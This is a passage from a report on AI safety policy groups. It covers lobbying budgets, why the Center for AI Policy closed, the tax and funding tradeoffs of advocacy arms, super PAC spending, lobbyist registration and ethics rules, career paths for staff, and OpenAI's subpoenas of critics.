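| CAIS Action Fund | $310,000 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | about $2.1 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million |
| All clients, AI-related work | almost $130 million |

The correction narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Together the two nonprofits spent the equivalent of about 2% of the AI-related total, although the compilers of these figures used different methods. Not all of the industry's money opposes regulation. Anthropic spent over $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and its main subjects included export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). An AI company will side with a safety group on some bills but ask for weaker rules than the group wants on others.

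The better-funded side doesn't always win. According to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying disclosures, ARI has lobbied on H.R. 1, the 2025 budget bill. The bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, which LawAI also worked on, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Governors, child safety groups and many others had also opposed the moratorium, so neither ARI nor LawAI can show how much its work contributed.

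### What happened to the Center for AI Policy

CAIP shows what a small advocacy group can do in two years and how quickly it can run out of money. It was a 501(c)(4) that wanted Congress to license the most powerful AI models and, unlike the Action Fund, had no large research charity alongside it. CAIP did its own lobbying with a team of three and reported $531,720 in lobbying from 2024 through the second quarter of 2025, according to Legis1.

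By the former employee's account, CAIP held over 406 meetings with congressional staff and gave eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. Three times, congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, including one that widened the powers of a safety office. CAIP also endorsed two candidates for Congress, which a charity may not do. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, later questioned the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, in language that resembled CAIP's questionnaire for candidates. CAIP ran out of money and closed in 2025.

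Three edits are few for more than 400 meetings, and an edit only matters if the bill passes. But CAIP expected its contacts to be useful later, when an emergency or a serious bill made Congress want advice, and it closed before that could happen. The former employee admitted that nobody really knows whether the work had an impact.

He had first thought funders simply disliked advocacy, but several people who knew them persuaded him that CAIP's own mistakes mattered more than he had believed. It had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. Other advocacy groups started in the same period without obvious money trouble, which also suggests the problem lay partly with CAIP.

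Funders' caution also played a part. Donors eagerly gave six-figure sums in 2024, but refusals were widespread in 2025, and many funders would back an advocacy group only if it had outstanding leaders and experienced staff. They feared that a clumsy group could polarize the issue or help pass a bad law, which would do much more damage than a wasted research grant. CAIP had tried to reduce this risk by building relationships with offices in both parties. Its defenders replied that AI would become a political issue whether or not safety groups took part.

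Some funders also worried that weak advocacy groups would use up the attention that stronger ones needed. The former employee thought a good meeting made aides more willing to hear from the next group. He pointed to Senator Richard Blumenthal, who spoke at a CAIP demonstration of AI risks and later went to other AI safety events. But if aides have only half an hour a year for AI, as CAIP's own advocate estimated, one poor meeting could waste most of it. Such limited time is a good reason both to fund advocates and to select them carefully.

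### What an arm costs its donors

Gifts to an advocacy arm are not tax-deductible, which makes them more expensive for large donors. Under the new federal rules, a donor with an adjusted gross income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity in 2026 can't deduct the first $25,000, or 0.5% of her income. Deducting the other $975,000 at 35% saves her $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs her $658,750. For the same cost, she could give an advocacy arm only $658,750.

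Considering only taxes, she should prefer the arm only if she thinks a dollar does at least 1.52 times as much good there. State taxes can raise that number, and gifts of stock complicate the calculation. For smaller gifts, the tax difference can disappear. A donor who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no deduction either way, because the gift doesn't exceed the 0.5% floor.

Institutional funders are a bigger obstacle. A private foundation may support a 501(c)(4), but it can't earmark the money for lobbying and has to monitor how the group spends it, so many foundations choose not to. Many donor-advised funds and corporate matching programs also exclude 501(c)(4)s or make it hard to give to them. This could matter a great deal for LawAI, since most of its listed grant money came through donor-advised funds. The people who recommended those grants might like the idea of an advocacy arm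 but be unable to pay for it from the same accounts.

Some large funders can give to advocacy groups but worry that doing so could hurt their reputations. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave ARI $3 million in August 2024. A donor who later searched its public list of AI grants found no other large gift to a 501(c)(4), though the list may be incomplete. An advocacy arm therefore depends heavily on wealthy individuals and companies, and both can cause trouble.

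### Public First Action and its donors

Public First Action lobbies for AI safeguards and supports three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. Its founders set it up to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favors light regulation and whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A research charity's advocacy arm could use the same legal freedoms, though Public First Action is not such an arm.

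A super PAC must disclose its donors, but a 501(c)(4) generally doesn't have to. If a donor gives to a 501(c)(4) and it passes the money to a super PAC, the public sees only the name of the 501(c)(4). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that at least $5.5 million reached super PACs this way through Public First Action in the first months of 2026, and calls this ironic for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. Leading the Future named the donors to its super PAC, though it also funds a 501(c)(4) that keeps its donors private.

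Anthropic was the only publicly known donor to Public First Action by then. It gave $20 million in February 2026 and in July promised another $20 million, and neither gift may pay for election work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The restriction keeps Anthropic's own money out of campaigns, but it has a limited effect on the group's budget, because Public First Action can use Anthropic's money for lobbying and spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Those donors had given about $60 million by the end of June.

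*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that, after the November elections, AI super PACs on both sides had spent a combined $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Public First's largest expenditure, about $15 million, supported Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, in a Democratic House primary. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat did little harm to the cause, but it is hard to see what the $15 million achieved. In the general election, most Republicans backed by either side in close races also lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs together had spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

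These results weaken one argument for an advocacy arm, that it can reward friendly politicians at election time. They provide little evidence about lobbying between elections, which costs far less and is what the Action Fund mainly does.

Taking money from an AI company also invites suspicion. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms, and treated Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as part of the same effort. Public First Action's supporters would answer that Anthropic is paying for stricter rules on its own industry. A skeptical legislator could still wonder whether those rules would burden Anthropic's smaller competitors more than Anthropic.

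Research charities can also keep their donors private, as LawAI's grants show. But a charity can't pass a secret gift to a super PAC, so the public has less reason to demand its donors' names. An advocacy arm could meet that demand by voluntarily naming its large donors, but it might lose those who want to remain anonymous.

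## How does the choice affect staff careers?

Federal lobbyist registration depends on what an employee does, whatever the employer's tax status. Joining an advocacy arm doesn't automatically make someone a registered lobbyist, and an employee of a research charity may have to be registered as one. Under the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a paid employee counts as a lobbyist after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their time for a client on lobbying over any three-month period. An organization that lobbies for itself is its own client, and it has to register only if it employs such a person and its total lobbying expenses exceed, or are expected to exceed, $16,000 in a quarter.

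Time spent on research and planning for a contact with an official counts as lobbying time, but someone who never contacts an official is not a lobbyist. The guidance gives the example of a lawyer who spends 25% of his time for a client on lobbying work but makes no contacts. A researcher at an advocacy arm could write memos all year without registering, while a colleague who takes those memos to Congress has to register.

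These rules differ from the tax rules. Bolder Advocacy's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025) explains that the registration rules also cover contacts about federal regulations, executive orders and programs. A charity's analyst who presses White House staff on export controls uses none of the charity's lobbying cap, but those contacts may count toward federal registration. The charity can choose to apply the tax definition to executive branch contacts, which may leave it fewer people to list as lobbyists. Grassroots and state lobbying count toward the tax cap but not toward federal registration, although states have their own registers.

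### One policy director, two employers

The policy director who earns $150,000 and gives 40% of her time to the advocacy arm works 208 of her 520 hours in a quarter for it. If she spends 52 of those hours on lobbying, including several calls to Senate aides, she is a lobbyist for the arm, because lobbying makes up 25% of her work for it, even though those hours are 10% of all her work. If she also spends 20 of her 312 charity hours on lobbying, or about 6%, she is not a lobbyist for the charity.

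Her 52 hours cost $3,750 in salary. If the arm also pays an outside firm $15,000 for lobbying that quarter, its lobbying expenses total at least $18,750, and it must register within 45 days and name her. Without the outside firm, it would probably stay below the $16,000 registration threshold.

This assumes that both organizations employ her, but often only the charity does, and the arm reimburses it. The guidance discusses lobbyists shared by a parent company and its subsidiaries, but not this arrangement. If the charity counted as a lobbying firm working for the arm, the threshold would be $3,500 of lobbying income a quarter, and her salary alone would exceed it. The two groups need legal advice before she makes the calls.

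A registered lobbyist must publicly report her federal political contributions twice a year, and her employer must publicly list any senior government or congressional post she held in the previous 20 years.

### Moving from lobbying into government

Registering as a lobbyist used to limit which government jobs a person could take. Presidents Obama (in 2009) and Biden (in *Executive Order 13989*, 2021) required their political appointees to sign ethics pledges that restricted anyone who had been a registered lobbyist in the previous two years. Such a person couldn't join an agency they had lobbied during that time. At any other agency, they had to stay out of the matters they had lobbied on, and the specific issue area around those matters, for two years. A former AI lobbyist might therefore have had to avoid the work an agency wanted to hire her for.

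The government could waive the limits on agencies and issue areas, and Biden's order let it consider, when doing so, whether the lobbying had been minor or for a nonprofit. The pledge didn't apply to career civil servants or congressional staff. The lobbyist rules didn't cover researchers who had never registered as lobbyists, but all appointees had to stay out of matters involving their former employers for two years.

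President Trump's first pledge, in 2017, barred former lobbyists for two years from matters on which they had lobbied. He revoked it on the last full day of that term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2021). He revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, according to The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025). Watchdog groups pressed him to replace it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*. As of June 2026, the Office of Government Ethics listed no advisory about a new pledge.

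Ordinary conflict-of-interest laws and regulations still apply. Under them, a new official should generally stay out of a specific matter involving an employer from the past year if a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality. This rule is the same for former researchers and former lobbyists.

For now, registering as a lobbyist creates few legal obstacles to a later government career, but that could change with the next president. If a new administration restored Biden's rule in January 2029, the two-year period would reach back to January 2027. Someone who expects to want a political appointment in that administration has a reason to be careful about registering after that date.

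### Moving from Congress to an AI group

Many advocates come from Congress, where senior staff face a one-year "cooling-off period" after leaving. In the House, it applies to people paid at a rate of at least $130,500 a year for 60 days or more of their last twelve months, according to the House Ethics Committee's *The 2026 Outside Earned Income Limit and Salaries Triggering the Financial Disclosure* (2026). The threshold is 75% of a member's salary and hasn't risen because members' pay has stayed at $174,000. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Employment Negotiations and Recusal Quick Reference* (2020) describes the Senate's limits.

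| Last job | Limit for one year if the person earned $130,500 or more | If the person earned less |
|---|---|---|
| House member's office | No contact with that member or the member's staff | No comparable limit |
| House committee | No contact with the committee's members or staff, or with anyone who was a member during the person's last year there | No comparable limit |
| Senator's office | No contact with anyone in the Senate | No lobbying of that office |
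| Senate committee | No contact with anyone in the Senate | No lobbying of that committee |

"Contact" here means trying to influence official decisions on someone else's behalf. This covers more than lobbying, so it can affect think tank staff too. The House Ethics Committee's *Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment for House Staff* (2024) warns that even requesting a meeting on a colleague's behalf can break the law, and that sitting silently in one may as well. A senior committee lawyer who moved to LawAI couldn't urge her old committee to amend an AI bill during her first year, but she could advise her new colleagues on how to do it if her name stayed off the work.

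Under an exemption, an employee of an accredited, nonprofit university may contact a former office immediately on the university's behalf, but an employee of an independent research institute may not. For a senior aide who wants to keep working with the same committee, the choice between a university center and a think tank may matter more than the choice between a charity and an advocacy arm.

Lower-paid Senate aides face the one-year limit if they become registered lobbyists or join an organization that employs one to influence legislation, under the rule reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Rule 37 Conflict of Interest*. An aide who goes to a charity with no registered lobbyist avoids it. Registration also affects the rest of the office. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Code of Official Conduct* (2026), Senate staff can't use the exception for gifts under $50 to accept anything from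 an organization that employs a lobbyist, so a researcher with a registered colleague can't rely on that exception to buy a Senate aide an inexpensive lunch.

Aides should check the ethics rules before they start looking for a new job. Those paid above a set threshold must notify their ethics committee within three business days of starting job negotiations, and must withdraw from any matter in which the prospective employer creates a conflict of interest.

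### Politics outside work

The ban on election campaigning applies to the charity, so employees may still volunteer for a candidate, donate, put up a yard sign or run for office in their own time and with their own money. They may not use the charity's email list, staff time or premises to help a candidate, or endorse one in its publications or at its official events. The IRS encourages the charity's leaders to say clearly when they are speaking as private citizens.

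Employees can lobby without pay for their own causes without having to register as lobbyists. But an employer may set stricter rules than the law does, and a group that depends on the trust of both parties has reason to do so. An advocacy arm can assign election work to its staff, within the legal limits that apply to it, though some people would rather not do it.

### Getting hired

Research fellowships are a visible way into research careers, and many people apply for them. LawAI received 6,089 applications for its seasonal fellowships in 2025, compared with 638 in 2024. Part of the rise came from a new winter program, but the summer fellowship alone drew 4,971 applications, nearly eight times the previous year's total. These are LawAI's own figures, and they show how many people want this work, not how many are qualified for it. The institute grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and expected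 to grow by another half in 2026.

The summer fellowship is paid and takes graduate law students, professionals and academics. For people further along in their careers, LawAI advertised one-year visiting posts in 2025, paying $100,000 to $121,000 for research scholars and $120,000 to $154,000 for senior research scholars. It preferred applicants with a legal background but didn't require experience with AI. Scholars could write academic articles or policy briefings and work directly with policymakers, so the job included some of the work advocates do.

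LawAI says that two of its former scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and that two more and a former summer fellow had accepted jobs there for 2026. Other alumni work at AI companies, universities and think tanks. LawAI chose to publicize these successes, and they don't show how a typical fellow fares. Some fellows had strong prospects before they joined. One featured alumna had clerked for two federal judges and worked as a State Department lawyer before becoming a LawAI scholar.

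Advocacy is harder to enter early in a career. The former CAIP employee wrote that most AI safety advocates have at least ten years' experience and that few junior openings exist. He added that people need a record as trusted advocates before anyone will fund them to become advocates. This is one person's impression, but two other cases are consistent with it. The CAIS Action Fund credits Varun Krovi with more than 15 years in policy and advocacy, and a lobbyist in Britain with five or six years' experience wrote in 2026 that six months to a year of looking had turned up only one or two AI safety roles.

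Advocacy groups have practical reasons to prefer experienced people. A researcher's weak draft can be reviewed before anyone outside sees it, but a supervisor hears about a new lobbyist's bad meeting only after it has happened. The field has perhaps a few dozen full-time advocates, so most groups also have nobody to spare for training. The former CAIP employee proposed a separate organization to train and place advocates, like those that already exist for European policy careers and for journalism.

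Until one exists, people usually get in through experience elsewhere, such as a job in a congressional or state legislative office, lobbying for another cause, or a government fellowship like Horizon's, though its funding is controversial. Another way in is to do research inside an advocacy group. The former CAIP employee met few congressional staff and mainly wrote reports that his colleagues handed out at briefings. For a junior applicant who writes well, such a research role may be a more realistic first job than lobbying.

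### Skills, independence and job security

Researchers usually leave a job with published work under their own names that law schools, agencies and companies can read. Advocates learn how to count votes, negotiate wording and tell which aide handles an issue. These skills are valuable but harder to prove, because much of the work is confidential and a bill's success has many causes, so former colleagues and congressional contacts have to vouch for them. The difference is smaller at advocacy groups that publish a lot. CAIP produced 122 blog posts and more than 70 newsletters in its two years, so some of its staff left with a portfolio.

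Researchers are generally freer than advocates to reach an unwelcome conclusion. LawAI advertised for people who make recommendations when they think the evidence supports them and "hold back" when it doesn't. An advocate has to defend the organization's position, including compromises they argued against internally, which can be difficult for someone who changes their mind. One person who left CAIP said they had become less hopeful about passing major legislation in the next few years and didn't think advocacy suited them. But researchers at a nonpartisan institute may have to be more guarded about their party politics than advocates at a group that openly takes sides.

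Neither kind of job is especially secure. A visiting scholar's post has a fixed one-year term, and a permanent job requires another application. An advocate may have an open-ended contract and still lose the job when donations stop, as CAIP's staff did. The organization's cash reserves and number of large donors are probably better predictors of job security than its tax status.

### Public exposure and the OpenAI subpoenas

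Advocates are more likely to make powerful opponents, and in 2025 some faced the consequences at home. Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and had earlier worked on SB 1047 at the CAIS Action Fund. In October 2025 he wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home that August, while he and his wife were having dinner. It demanded his private communications with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting California's SB 53, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using an unrelated lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

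The lawsuit was Elon Musk's case against OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who funded the group and whether Musk was involved. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode. OpenAI's explanation is a plausible reason to ask about Musk and funding, but it doesn't easily explain why the company needed an advocate's messages to legislators about a state bill.

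Encode was one of at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas, according to NBC News. Another was the San Francisco Foundation, a charity, so charity status gave no protection. All the recipients had publicly criticized OpenAI, and most had objected to its restructuring. A researcher who signs an open letter or helps write a court brief could face similar demands, while an advocate who works quietly on chip exports might never face them.

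Researchers can also become public figures in less alarming ways. In 2025, LawAI's staff discussed the order against state AI laws with CNN, the Financial Times, Politico and other outlets. Press attention helps many careers, but it also makes a person's views easy for a future employer to find.

### Questions for an employer

The words "policy analyst" can describe a legal scholar or a lobbyist, so a candidate should ask about the work itself:

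- In a typical month, how many hours would I spend on research, on meetings with officials and on preparing for those meetings? Who decides when we take a position on a bill?
- Do you expect me to register as a lobbyist? If that changes, will you tell me before I make the second contact?
- Which corporation would employ me? If I work for two, who supervises me in each, and how do I record my time?
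- Does anyone here already have to register, and would that limit my contact with my old office in Congress?
- May I publish under my own name, disagree with the organization in public, or volunteer for a candidate? Could you assign me election work?
- How many months of spending do you have in reserve, and what share of your income comes from the largest donor? Can I know who that donor is?
- If someone subpoenas me over my work here, will you pay for a lawyer who represents me as well as the organization?
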